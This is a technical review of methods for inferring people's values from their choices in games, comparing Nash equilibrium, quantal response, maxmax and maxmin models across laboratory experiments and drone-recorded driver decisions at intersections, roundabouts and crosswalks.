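Kinks are a much smaller problem than jumps, but they weaken the guarantees of standard software. Chui and colleagues use L-BFGS-B, a limited-memory version of the BFGS optimisation method that allows bounds on the parameters. Asl and Overton (2020), in *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions*, found that limited-memory BFGS often broke down before reaching a good solution on functions with kinks, while full BFGS was consistently reliable. They chose difficult test problems,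 so estimating a handful of parameters may well go better. Gebken (2025), in *Technical results on the convergence of quasi-Newton methods for nonsmooth optimization*, describes theoretical convergence results as "almost non-existent" even for full BFGS.

When there is only one unknown value, the analyst can check the answer by trying many values in turn and fitting the other parameters at each. Another option is to smooth the inner maximum too, replacing it with

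(1/*μ*) ln Σ_*b* exp[*μu*(*a*, *b*)]

With two columns and *μ* = 50, the smoothed maximum is at most 0.014 above the true maximum. The same formula with a negative *μ* smooths the minimum.

### A population with both kinds of player

Some people might respond to others while some follow simpler rules. Chui and colleagues handle this by assuming that a share *β* of players is nonstrategic and the rest respond quantally. If *aᵢg* is the action that player *i* took in game *g*, the log-likelihood is

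ln *L* = Σᵢ Σ_*g* ln[*βf*(*aᵢg*) + (1 − *β*)*q*(*aᵢg*)]

Here *f* is the probability that quantal-linear4 assigns to the action, and *q* is the probability that a strategic player would choose it. Both depend on the unknown utilities. The computer searches for the utilities, the share *β*, the two precisions and the weights on the simple rules that together maximize this sum.

The analyst calculates *q* from the observed frequencies of the other participants' actions. These include the actions of nonstrategic players, so a strategic player in this model correctly allows for them. Using observed frequencies also saves a lot of work, because the analyst doesn't have to solve for a new equilibrium for each set of parameters in the search.

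Suppose the other car speeds up in 40% of encounters. A strategic driver with a safety weight of 0.2 gets 0.184 less utility on average from turning than from waiting, so at *λ* = 5 he turns 28% of the time. If half of drivers are strategic and the other half turn 52% of the time, as in the earlier mixture, the model predicts a turn in 40% of encounters.

This shortcut doesn't work in the cognitive hierarchy, because a level-2 player responds only to levels 0 and 1, and the data don't show which actions came from those levels. So the analyst has to calculate the lower levels' behaviour from the model.

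Including nonstrategic players also limits how much one strange choice can affect the estimate. Chui and colleagues approximate exact Nash reasoning by setting *λ* to 100, in games with payoffs of up to 100 points. A single mistake that loses 10 points then lowers the log-likelihood by about 1,000, so the search may settle on whatever utilities make the worst few mistakes look smaller. If half the players are nonstrategic and half of their choices are random, every choice in a game with three actions has a probability of at least 1/12, so no single choice can lower the log-likelihood by more than about 2.5.

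The formula above treats each choice as if the player's type were drawn afresh. If people keep the same type, the analyst should multiply each type's probabilities across all of a player's games before averaging over types. For example, suppose half the drivers turn 90% of the time and half turn 10% of the time. Two turns by the same driver have a probability of 25% if the type is redrawn and 41% if it stays the same. (The paper prints a formula for each case but swaps their descriptions.)

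### Separating precision from value

Quantal response creates a new ambiguity because utilities appear in the formula only multiplied by *λ*. Someone who cares a lot about the outcome but is prone to error can behave exactly like someone who cares less and is less prone to error.

Suppose we want to know how much a person values each unit of some good. Option A gives 3 units and option B gives 1, and the person chooses A 73% of the time. If each unit is worth *v* and the person chooses with precision *λ*, the log of the odds of choosing A is *λ* × 2*v*, which must be about 1. A value of 5 with a precision of 0.1 fits this, and so does a value of 50 with a precision of 0.01. More choices between amounts of the good wouldn't help, because they would all depend on the same product, *λv*. Adding quantal-linear4 wouldn't help either, because multiplying *v* by ten multiplies every best case, worst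 case, gap and total by ten, and dividing *λ*₀ by ten cancels this out.

Chui and colleagues solve the problem by including money:

utility = *v* × units + payment

The analyst knows the payments, which are in the same currency as *v*. Suppose option A now costs an extra 6, and the person chooses it only 60% of the time. The log of the odds has fallen from 1 to about 0.4, so *λ* × 6 = 0.6. The precision *λ* is therefore 0.1, and each unit is worth 5. Estimates made without the payments were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

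The payments have to vary separately from the amounts of the good. If every unit always cost 3, each choice would depend only on *λ*(*v* − 3), and the analyst still couldn't separate *λ* from *v*.

The estimated precision, *λ*, also depends on the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that multiplying all payoffs by some number divides the estimated *λ* by the same number. A precision of 0.05 for payoffs in cents becomes 5 for payoffs in dollars. (Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2013 paper states this conversion backwards.) Estimates of people's precision from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are in the same units.

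Drivers at a junction don't pay each other, but fixing the overall size of the weights can also set the scale of their utilities. In the right-turn game the weights sum to 1, so waiting for a slowing car always gives 0.6 more utility than turning. If a driver waits in 95% of those encounters, *λ* must be about 4.9. If he also waits in 70% of encounters with an accelerating car, his safety weight is about 0.47. The encounters with a slowing car now help to estimate the safety weight, although they gave no information about it under exact equilibrium reasoning.

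This works only because we have assumed the scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* shows that assuming the wrong scale gives the wrong precision but leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. So we can still estimate how much progress this driver would give up for a point of safety. But if another driver gives safety the same weight relative to progress and chooses more consistently, we can't tell whether she makes fewer errors or cares more about both.

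## Laboratory games with known utilities

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, watch how people play, and check which reasoning model best describes the choices. They can also hide some of the payoffs from an estimation method and see whether it recovers them from the choices.

The utilities are not known perfectly even here. An experimenter controls how much money each outcome pays, but not how much a participant minds earning more or less than the other player.

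### How often people follow maxmax and maxmin

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, asked students at the University of Arizona to play 18 different games without learning how their partners had played. They then estimated which of nine rules each student followed, allowing for errors. In one game, the row player faced these choices (each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the partner's):

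| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 72, 59 | 26, 20 |
| Middle | 33, 14 | 59, 92 |
| Bottom | 28, 83 | 85, 61 |

Maxmin selects Middle, where the worst case is 33, and maxmax selects Bottom, where the best case is 85. The only equilibrium pairs Top with Left. In games of this type, 22% of choices matched the equilibrium, compared with about 90% in games where the player had a dominant action.

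Among the 45 students in the main treatment, the estimated share of maxmin players was zero and that of equilibrium players was 4%. Half the students seemed to choose the best response to a partner who treats all of the student's actions as equally likely.

The share of maxmax players was harder to estimate because, in all 18 games, maxmax leads to the same action as best responding to a partner who is equally likely to choose any action. Together, these two rules accounted for 24% of students.

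To separate the equal-odds rule from maxmax, Costa-Gomes and colleagues recorded which payoffs students looked at. The screen hid each payoff in a box, and students could open only one box at a time. A student following the equal-odds rule has to compare or add up payoffs systematically, while a maxmax player can look for the largest number in any order. With this evidence included, an estimated 45% of students followed the equal-odds rule, 2% followed maxmax and 4.5% followed maxmin.

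The last two figures correspond to one or two people each. The supposed maxmin players also made so many errors that Costa-Gomes and colleagues had very little confidence in that estimate. The low figure for maxmax is uncertain because almost any pattern of looking is compatible with maxmax, so looking patterns could provide little evidence for it.

Given how the other students played these games, a maxmin player could expect to earn $20.93, less than the $24.19 for an equilibrium player or the $24.93 for someone who correctly predicted how often others took each action.

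Haruvy, Stahl and Wilson (1999), in *Evidence for optimistic and pessimistic behavior in normal-form games*, looked specifically for maxmax and maxmin players. They found a few maxmax players and no maxmin players, according to Costa-Gomes and colleagues. An earlier method of analysis would have classified most of those maxmax players as "worldly", meaning that they best respond to a realistic mixture of other types. An analyst who leaves maxmax off the list of types can therefore mistake simple optimism for sophisticated reasoning about other people.

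### Leaning towards good worst cases

People may pay attention to worst cases even if hardly anyone follows maxmin exactly. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated from 13,863 choices in ten experiments that about 37% of players were nonstrategic. They used the linear4 model, which mixes four exact rules with random choice. Random choice received nearly half of the weight within the nonstrategic group, which leaves at most about a fifth of all choices for the four rules together. Of the four, fairness had the largest weight and maxmax the second largest, while maxmin had only a small weight.

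They also tried a larger model, linear8, which adds a graded version of each rule, much like the soft rules in quantal-linear4. The graded best-case and worst-case rules had the two highest weights, which were about equal. Random choice almost disappeared, and the estimated share of nonstrategic players rose to 65%.

Much of what looked like random choice in the smaller model may therefore have been a tendency to favour actions with good best or worst cases. The larger model predicted new games slightly better, which gives some support to this interpretation and suggests that soft versions of maxmax and maxmin are more realistic than the exact rules.

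The weight on fairness is ambiguous. Participants might have used equal payoffs as a shortcut for choosing an action, as the model assumes, or they might have cared about equality, in which case their utilities differed from the money payoffs. Setting the payments doesn't solve the usual problem of separating reasoning from values.

### Simple rules are not enough

Perhaps nonstrategic rules would explain more of the data if researchers didn't have to specify them in advance. *ElementaryNet* tests this with a neural network that can learn only nonstrategic rules. The data consist of 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 experiments.

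The *ElementaryNet* paper compares its network with GameNet, an earlier and less restricted one. GameNet has one part meant to describe nonstrategic players and another that describes players who respond to them. The *ElementaryNet* paper proves that the first part can itself imitate a player who responds, with errors, to a maxmax opponent. GameNet's "nonstrategic" predictions could therefore reflect strategic reasoning.

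Used alone, ElementaryNet predicted much worse than GameNet's first part. It even predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters, in which the nonstrategic players choose at random. ElementaryNet can represent maxmax, maxmin, minimax regret, fairness and total-payoff rules, and mixtures of them. Its poor predictions are therefore good evidence that no such mixture fully describes how people played these games.

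ElementaryNet's accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's when the researchers added one level of players who respond, with errors, to its predictions. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, possibly because the larger models fitted noise in the training data.

*ElementaryNet* also did about as well when it scored outcomes in four fixed ways as when it could learn its own scores. The fixed scores were the player's payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum and their difference. This suggests that the familiar simple rules use adequate information, provided the model also includes people who respond to others.

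### Recovering a hidden value

A model that predicts choices well might still recover the wrong utilities. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* tests recovery directly by treating a known value as unknown and estimating it with several models.

Chui, Hartline and Wright recruited 185 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for their main treatment. Each person played 24 symmetric games in random order against the choices of the previous participant. Each game had three actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 100 points. The average bonus was $2.58, or about 11 cents per game.

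The researchers then reinterpreted each payoff as a quantity of a good plus a payment. Suppose a cell pays 60 points and the good's hidden value is 20 points per unit. The computer might turn this into 2 units and a payment of 20, or 4 units and a payment of −20. An analyst who guesses a value of 30 would calculate payoffs of 80 and 100 for the two versions, although the participant saw 60 in either case.

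This method lets researchers reuse the same choices with any hidden value. Chui and colleagues used values of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and split the payoffs at random in 25 ways for each. They measured relative error, the size of the mistake divided by the true value, so an error of 0.10 means the estimate is 10% too high or too low.

They also tested whether the estimates were useful for predicting welfare, which here means the participants' average payoff. They fitted each model to half the games and predicted welfare in the other half. The results were:

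| Model | Value error at 5 | Value error at 80 | Estimates within 10% | Welfare error at 5 | Welfare error at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 10.41 | 0.20 | 12% | 16.81 | 0.30 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.14 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with random players | 8.27 | 0.10 | 33% | 12.96 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with random players | 1.93 | 0.08 | 52% | 5.86 | 0.11 |
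| Quantal-linear4 alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 45% | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with quantal-linear4 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 70% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with quantal-linear4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The column for estimates within 10% covers all five hidden values. The cognitive hierarchy model with quantal-linear4 did best overall. When the true value was 5, its estimates were off by 0.3 on average, compared with 52 for Nash equilibrium.

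### Why Nash equilibrium did so badly at low values

The large error of 10.41 probably exaggerates how misleading the equilibrium assumption is. In this experiment, the problem's difficulty shouldn't depend on the hidden value.

For example, if the units in a cell are worth 40 points in total, the cell has 8 units when the hidden value is 5 and half a unit when it is 80. An analyst who guesses twice the true value overstates the cell's payoff by 40 points in both cases, so the calculated payoffs depend only on the ratio of the guess to the true value. If the computer always found the value with the highest likelihood, each model's relative error would be about the same at 5 as at 80, apart from chance variation in the random splits.

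Ordinary quantal response equilibrium and the three models with quantal-linear4 behave as expected. The errors of the other three models are between 20 and 80 times larger when the true value is 5 than when it is 80, probably because of the numerical search. If the search starts from the same guess or has the same upper limit every time, its errors can be much larger relative to the true value when that value is small.

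Adding random players may make the search harder. If a poor guess at the value makes the choices look senseless, the computer can improve the fit by treating more people as random. The value then has little effect on the likelihood, which makes the guess harder to correct. Quantal-linear4 players respond to payoffs, so their choices still provide information about the value.

Whatever the exact cause, an analyst using the same software would have made the same mistakes. But the table is better evidence about complete estimation procedures than about reasoning models alone.

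### Which part of the model matters

Adding quantal-linear4 players to the Nash model raised the share of estimates within 10% from 12% to 69%, almost the same as the 70% for quantal response equilibrium with quantal-linear4. Chui and colleagues conclude that describing nonstrategic players well matters more than the choice of strategic model.

Including strategic players still helps. Without them, quantal-linear4 came within 10% of the true value only 45% of the time, slightly less often than ordinary quantal response equilibrium. Its welfare predictions were also worse at four of the five hidden values and equally accurate at the other, 40. These data therefore give little reason to prefer simple rules alone to a model of responsive players who make errors.

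Soft choice also matters. The exact version, linear4, never came within 10% of the true value with any strategic model, partly because its jumps made the search fail. When combined with quantal response equilibrium, a softened version with its precision fixed at 1 did about as well as quantal-linear4, with a 71% success rate, but it never succeeded without strategic players.

The experiment is less informative about how many people are nonstrategic. When quantal response equilibrium included quantal-linear4 players, their estimated share ranged from 42% to 58%, depending on the hidden value. The participants' choices were the same each time, so this variation came from the analysis. In games that the researchers chose to make levels of reasoning easier to distinguish, the estimates ranged from 67% to 79%.

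The method of calculation made an even larger difference. In one comparison, solving for the equilibrium instead of using the observed frequencies of play raised the estimated nonstrategic share from about 50% to between 80% and 88%. The estimated values barely changed. When the true value was 5, the average estimate was 4.86 with one method and 4.92 with the other. Researchers can therefore estimate what people value fairly accurately while remaining very unsure how many of them reason strategically.

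### Limits of the hidden-value test

Participants saw only total payoffs, not units or payments. The researchers chose this design to prevent arithmetic mistakes and to ensure that they knew the correct answer. But real buyers have to decide for themselves what 3 units and a payment of 15 are worth, and they may be inconsistent or focus more on the units or the payment. The experiment can't show how well the models work for such buyers.

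Every participant also had the same value per unit and could see the other player's payoffs. In most markets, people value things differently and don't know each other's values. A model that recovers one shared value might do worse at estimating a range of values, especially if people who value the good more also reason differently.

The confidence intervals for the average errors mainly reflect variation across the 25 random splits of the payoffs, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new participants. Three further treatments, with 663 participants in total, used different games or showed everyone the games in the same order. The qualitative results were the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

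The main difficulty in comparing maxmax, maxmin and equilibrium is that quantal-linear4 also includes random choice, a fairness rule and a total-payoff rule, any of which could explain much of its success. A direct test would be to fit soft maxmax and soft maxmin separately to the same choices and compare the values recovered.

### Inferring payoffs from repeated play

Chui and colleagues studied people who saw each game only once. People who play the same game many times can learn what to expect, so equilibrium should describe them better.

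Noti tested this kind of inference with data from Selten and Chmura's experiment on 12 games with two actions per player. In each of 108 sessions, four row players and four column players played one of the games for 200 rounds. Noti hid one of the game's eight payoffs at a time, estimated it from the average frequency of each action in the session, and compared the estimate with its true value.

Suppose the column player goes left 40% of the time. The row player gets an unknown payoff *x* from Up if the column player goes left and 0 if she goes right, while Down pays 2 and 6 respectively. If the row player uses both actions in a Nash equilibrium, they must be equally good:

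0.4*x* = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6

This gives *x* = 11 however often the row player chooses Up, but the quantal response estimate also depends on that frequency. If the row player chooses Up 60% of the time and has a precision of 1.05, Up must be slightly better than Down, and *x* is about 12.

Noti compared these two methods with four others. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22, and typical error here means the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes:

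| Method | What it assumes about players | Typical error | Estimates within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | They are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with less regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | They best respond to a small sample of the other side's past actions | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | They choose the action that paid most in a small sample | 2.59 | 85% |
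| Impulse balance | They move towards the action that would have paid more, and losses count double | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | They respond to each other with errors | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | They best respond exactly | 3.41 | 69% |

Nash equilibrium was again the least accurate, but by a much smaller margin than at the low values in the other experiment. Experience may partly explain this. Noti's task was also easier, because the analyst knew seven of the eight payoffs and the method could only give estimates from 0 to 22. When Noti allowed estimates up to 40, every method became less accurate, and impulse balance did worse than Nash equilibrium.

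The comparison is somewhat biased towards the sampling methods and quantal response, because their settings, such as a sample of 12 past actions, came from fitting the same experiment with all the payoffs known. Quantal regret used a general rule of thumb and still had the lowest typical error, although its advantage was statistically clear only over impulse balance and Nash equilibrium.

None of the six methods assumes maxmax or maxmin. Unless actions tied, a player who followed either rule exactly would take the same action in all 200 rounds, so neither rule alone would predict that a player chooses an action, say, 60% of the time. The impulse balance method does use the maxmin payoff, which a player can guarantee, as the dividing line between gains and losses. A player can therefore care about the worst case without always choosing the maxmin action.

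### Optimism that depends on the game

If maxmax and maxmin reflected a person's general outlook, an optimist in one game should also be an optimist in the next. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, studied 228 people in Berlin who each played two games, with payoffs in euros:

| Game | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20 if the other plays safe, 15 if not | 25 if the other also takes the risk, 5 if not |
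| Entry game | 20 if the other takes the risk, 15 if not | 25 if the other plays safe, 5 if not |

The participants also said how likely they thought others were to take each action, and how much money they would accept instead of playing. Bruttel and colleagues compared these amounts with what the same people would accept instead of lotteries with known probabilities. Someone who valued the chosen action more than a lottery with the probabilities they had stated may have liked depending on another person, or may have given extra weight to the higher payoff. The researchers could separate these two explanations because they asked about both actions.

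In general, the median participant neither liked nor disliked depending on another person. But in the stag hunt, the median participant acted as if the higher payoff from the chosen action were 6.5 percentage points less likely than they had said, and in the entry game, as if it were 21.4 points more likely. These figures exclude about 100 people, mostly because they gave inconsistent answers, but the direction was the same when Bruttel and colleagues included nearly everyone.

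This kind of optimism is different from maxmax. In the entry game, someone who plays safe might say the other player is equally likely to take either action. Ignoring risk aversion, the safe action is then worth €17.50 and the risky one €15. With an optimism of 21.4 points, this person gives a weight of 71.4% to the other player taking the risk, which raises the value of the safe action to €18.57 and lowers that of the risky one to €10.72. A maxmax player would take the risk, because they consider the best case for each action separately.

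The choices provide a simpler test. For anyone who prefers more money to less, maxmax selects the risky action in both games and maxmin selects the safe action in both. According to the printed payoff tables, 81 of the 126 participants with consistent answers chose the risky action in the stag hunt, but 101 chose the safe one in the entry game. So at least 56 people chose the risky action in the stag hunt and the safe one in the entry game, which is inconsistent with both rules. An observer who inferred from their stag hunt choices that they followed maxmax would have predicted the wrong action in the entry game.

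## Real drivers at intersections, roundabouts and crosswalks

Sarkar and colleagues applied maxmax, maxmin and equilibrium reasoning to drone recordings of real traffic, and looked for a safety weight or safety threshold that could explain each driver's choice. In the laboratory studies, researchers could compare their estimates with a value they had hidden, but nobody knows what these drivers valued, so the estimates here cannot be checked that way.

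### From drone footage to games

The first recordings come from a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. Sarkar and Czarnecki filmed it with a drone around midday and paid a company to extract the paths of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians from the video (*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, 2020). The researchers later added recordings of a roundabout and a crosswalk.

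Each game centres on one driver with a decision to make. Sarkar's thesis explains who else counts as a player:

| Setting | Games | Deciding driver | Other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1,667 | About to turn left or right | One vehicle going straight through |
| Roundabout | 2,441 | About to enter | Nearby vehicles in the roundabout or about to enter it |
| Crosswalk | 288 | About to drive across it | Pedestrians on it or about to step onto it |

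Every player can wait or proceed. The researchers generated 20 possible trajectories for each manoeuvre, half of them aggressive, which for a vehicle meant accelerating at more than 2 m/s². They classified a driver's actual trajectory as waiting or proceeding by matching it to the generated trajectory closest in length.

When several road users were on the same stretch of road or crosswalk, the game includes only one, chosen at random. Sarkar therefore doesn't assess the other players' choices at roundabouts and crosswalks. Leaving out the others could also affect the deciding driver. A maxmin driver facing six pedestrians would worry about the worst that any of them might do, but the game might include only one.

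The 2020 study scored progress as the length of the driver's trajectory divided by 100 metres, capped at 1. This formula can't give a negative score, so the odd score of −0.5 in the right-turn game can't have come from it. The safety score rose from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the smallest gap to another vehicle grew.

### Which choices the models could explain

The pass rate is the share of games in which at least one parameter was rationalisable. With safety weights, it was 100% for all three reasoning models in all three settings. With safety thresholds, the pass rates were:

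| Reasoning model | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Maxmin | 72.28% | 56.87% | 64.3% |

With weights, every model passed every game, so the result doesn't show how drivers reason. Sarkar and colleagues suggest two reasons why weights did better than thresholds. Their approximate solver for maxmax and maxmin may find solutions too easily, and weighting may make the chosen action look closer to optimal. The solver can't be the whole explanation, because the equilibrium weights came from a linear program and also passed every game. In the thesis, Sarkar had gone further and suggested that drivers might really weigh their objectives, contrary to the threshold models of traffic psychology.

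The pass rates may have a less interesting explanation. Waiting is usually safer, and proceeding usually makes more progress. If this holds whatever others do, then under all three reasoning models a safety weight of 1 explains every decision to wait and a weight of 0 explains every decision to proceed. Drivers who decided by tossing a coin would then also have a pass rate of 100%.

Calculating the pass rate for the manoeuvre each driver *didn't* choose would be a more informative test. If a model could have explained both manoeuvres in most games, its success is weak evidence about drivers. In the right-turn game, for example, equilibrium with a threshold can explain all four outcomes, while maxmin can explain only the two in which the driver waits. Equilibrium's higher pass rates at roundabouts and crosswalks could therefore be due to its flexibility. Maxmax and maxmin are almost impossible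 to tell apart on this evidence, because they differ by at most three games at the intersection and the roundabout, and by seven or eight at the crosswalk.

### Why thresholds should have passed too

The gap between weights and thresholds is puzzling because thresholds of 1 and −1 work almost exactly like safety weights of 1 and 0. The only difference is that at a threshold of −1, outcomes with a safety score of −1 still count as unsafe.

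Under equilibrium, the difference in utility between two manoeuvres changes linearly with the weight. If the chosen manoeuvre is worse at weights of both 0 and 1, it is worse at every weight in between. So if any weight explains the choice, either 0 or 1 does, and the matching extreme threshold should too. Yet in 32% of the intersection games, Sarkar and colleagues found a weight but no threshold.

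Several things could have caused this:

- Many drivers may have chosen manoeuvres with a safety score of exactly −1. On an S-shaped curve, a computer can round the scores for very small gaps to −1.
- The solver may have used negative weights, which the printed program doesn't forbid. These can explain almost any choice between two manoeuvres.
- The code may have differed from the published description, for example by comparing individual trajectories instead of the two manoeuvres.

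The published results don't show which of these happened, but none of these possibilities would be a reason to think that drivers weigh safety against progress instead of using a threshold.

The same argument applies to maxmax and maxmin if each manoeuvre's progress does not depend on what the others do, as would be the case under the 2020 formula with one trajectory per manoeuvre. The column with the best safety score would then have the best weighted sum at every weight, so the constraints would be linear and the error in the printed program would be harmless. So maxmax and maxmin may have been easier to handle in practice than the right-turn example suggests.

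### Weights at the extremes, thresholds in the middle

The estimated safety weights bunched near the low and high ends of the range in most cases, whichever reasoning model Sarkar and colleagues assumed. They conclude that drivers mostly put heavy weight on either safety or progress. The distributions of thresholds usually had a single peak and an average near 0, which they interpret as stability across models and situations.

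Both patterns could come at least partly from how they chose one number from each recovered set. For weights, they chose the number that maximised the utility of the driver's action, which in the right-turn game gave 0 or 1 even for drivers with weights close to 0.4. They explain the bunching similarly. If a driver proceeded, that choice scores higher when judged by progress alone than by both objectives. The calculation would give this result even for a driver who cared about both.

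For thresholds, they plotted the centre of each interval. If a choice is compatible with every threshold from −1 to 1, the centre is 0, so an uninformative choice looks like evidence of a moderate driver. Applying both methods to the right-turn game gives:

| Observed choice and assumed model | Weight with highest utility | Middle of the weights | Middle of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited as the other car sped up, equilibrium | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
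| Waited, maxmax | 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Waited, maxmin | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Turned as the other car sped up, equilibrium | 0 | 0.20 | −0.95 |

(The maxmax thresholds have a gap, so the table uses the midpoint of their outer limits.) For a driver who waits, the weight is extreme and the threshold moderate under every model, even though both describe the same choice. This is an inference from the method. Measuring how much of the bunching it explains would require rerunning the analysis with the same selection rule for both parameters, or simulating drivers with known weights in the same games and checking what weights the method recovers.

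### Faster drivers

Sarkar and colleagues also compared drivers at different speeds, separately for each setting and reasoning model. The estimated weights differed significantly in 72% of the comparisons and the thresholds in 42%. Wherever the difference was significant, faster drivers had lower safety weights or lower thresholds.

Chance alone would make about 5% of comparisons significant at the level used, so speed is very probably related to the estimates. It is less clear that faster drivers care less about safety. If the method gives most drivers who wait a weight near 1 and most who proceed a weight near 0, the average weight mainly measures how many waited. Drivers who are already moving fast may be more likely to proceed, perhaps because stopping is harder or because they have seen a large gap in the traffic. The smaller number of significant differences for thresholds is also hard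 to interpret, because taking the middle of wide intervals pulls the estimates towards 0.

### Predicting what drivers do next

Inferred weights might still be useful for prediction. Sarkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the games to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this 30 times. From the training games they built a regression tree, which grouped cases by driving task, setting, reasoning model and the driver's speed, and predicted the average weight or threshold in each group. They used these predictions to calculate utilities in the test games, then checked how often each model predicted the correct manoeuvre.

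Sarkar and colleagues tested maxmax, maxmin, two levels of level-*k* reasoning, Nash equilibrium, a leader–follower model, a rule of always waiting, and a best response to people who always wait. They report that learned parameters predicted better than fixed weights of 0.5 for every model, though this comparison means little for the always-wait rule, which makes the same prediction whatever the weights. Weights predicted better at the intersection and roundabout, and thresholds at the crosswalk. They suggest that thresholds suit situations in which drivers are especially cautious. The always-wait rule predicted poorly.

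Better predictions don't require correct weights, though. Suppose that in the right-turn game, 80% of fast drivers turn when the other car speeds up. The method gives a weight of 0 to those who turn and 1 to those who wait, so the tree predicts a weight of 0.2 for fast drivers. An equilibrium driver with that weight turns, so the prediction is right 80% of the time. Equal weights predict that everyone waits, which is right 20% of the time. Both accuracy rates would be the same if the true weights were 0.38 for every driver who turned and 0.40 for every driver who waited.

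A harder test would compare the learned weights with a tree that predicts the manoeuvre directly from the same characteristics. If the direct tree did equally well, the inferred utilities would add nothing to the predictions. Fixed weights of 0.5 are an easy baseline to beat because nobody fitted them to the data.

### Different models, very different thresholds

In 2020, Sarkar and Czarnecki took the opposite approach to the same intersection, fixing the weights in advance and comparing 25 models of reasoning. Nash equilibrium with errors fitted best overall, but fit varied more between situations than between models. The best model also depended on which ones were compared. When Sarkar compared 30 models for the thesis, the best one assumed that drivers expect others to follow the traffic rules and respond accordingly.

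Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, let the safety threshold vary as well. They used 1,678 games from intersections in Waterloo and Germany, in which drivers could revise their decision every two seconds. A game counted as a match if some combination of thresholds would make the model produce the observed behaviour. For the 1,103 left turns in Waterloo, they found:

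| Model | Games matched | Average threshold in matched games |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | 33% | 0.02 |
| Wait if waiting is safe enough, otherwise proceed | 82% | 0.82 |
| Proceed if proceeding is safe enough, otherwise wait | 18% | 0.87 |
| Best response to drivers who follow the last two rules | 55% | 0.19 |
| Nash equilibrium, but accepting any action that is safe enough | 69% | −0.84 |
| Nash equilibrium, but accepting other versions of the best manoeuvre | 30% | −0.10 |

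A threshold of 0.82 describes a very cautious driver, and one of −0.84 describes a driver who would accept almost any danger. The averages cover partly different games, because each includes only the games its model matched. But at least half of the games must have matched both the rule that averaged 0.82 and the equilibrium model, which averaged −0.84. This is the most direct evidence from real traffic that the assumed reasoning can greatly change the inferred values.

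Together, the two simple rules matched every game in both countries, which Sarkar and colleagues see as a sign that such rules describe drivers well. The same doubt applies here as to the 100% pass rate. One rule favours waiting, the other favours proceeding, and the threshold for each can be chosen freely, so a driver who fitted neither would be surprising.

They also point out that if most drivers have moderate thresholds, between −0.5 and 0.5, the equilibrium model, with an average of −0.84, is less plausible than the best-response model, with an average of 0.19. The argument is reasonable, but it uses an assumption about drivers' values to choose a reasoning model, so an analyst who relied on it couldn't then present the resulting thresholds as independent evidence that drivers are moderate. The same assumption would also make the simple rules doubtful, since their averages are above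 0.8.

### Later driving studies

Researchers have since inferred drivers' objectives with other reasoning models, though the studies below don't repeat the comparison of maxmax, maxmin and equilibrium on recorded traffic.

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) comes closest. Song used quantal response to estimate the utilities of drivers on German motorways who had the chance to cut into a small gap in the next lane. The simplest version of the model, in which the driver behind the gap is nonstrategic and equally likely to yield or keep going, predicted 75.1% of outcomes correctly. The next version, in which that driver is supposed to respond strategically, predicted 76.4%.

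Always predicting that the driver would stay in lane would have been right 78.5% of the time. Song explains that the models give up some overall accuracy to catch more of the rarer cut-ins. Even so, the strategic version caught only 24% of them, compared with 33.4% for the nonstrategic version, although the strategic version's cut-in predictions were right more often.

These results are weak evidence about whether drivers reason strategically. The second version also used more measurements of the traffic, which could explain its higher accuracy. More importantly, Song assumed that cutting in is worth the same whether or not the other driver yields, so the other driver's behaviour and utilities drop out of the calculation. In both versions, the driver deciding whether to cut in is therefore nonstrategic in Wright and Leyton-Brown's sense.

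Some of Song's estimates also reflect the method's limits on the weights, which had to lie between −2 and 2. In the simplest version, the weight on safety when cutting in and the weights on comfort and efficiency when staying were all exactly 2. They would probably have been higher without the limit, so they don't show how much drivers care about each objective relative to the others.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues developed a second method alongside the one for correlated equilibrium. It assumes that each driver repeatedly responds, with errors, to the other's last action. Drivers need to remember only that action, so they don't need a traffic light or shared signal. Both methods were tested on simulated traffic. Khan and colleagues, who allow drivers to misjudge each other's aims, also used simulations, in their case of lane changes.

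Other work builds different depths of reasoning into a model without estimating them. *CHARMS* (2025), a level-*k* model of driving, assumes that every driver thinks others reason exactly one level below them, citing evidence that people are overconfident. A review of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), suggests that researchers could instead use recorded traffic to estimate how many drivers reason at each level. They would also need to know or estimate what the drivers want.
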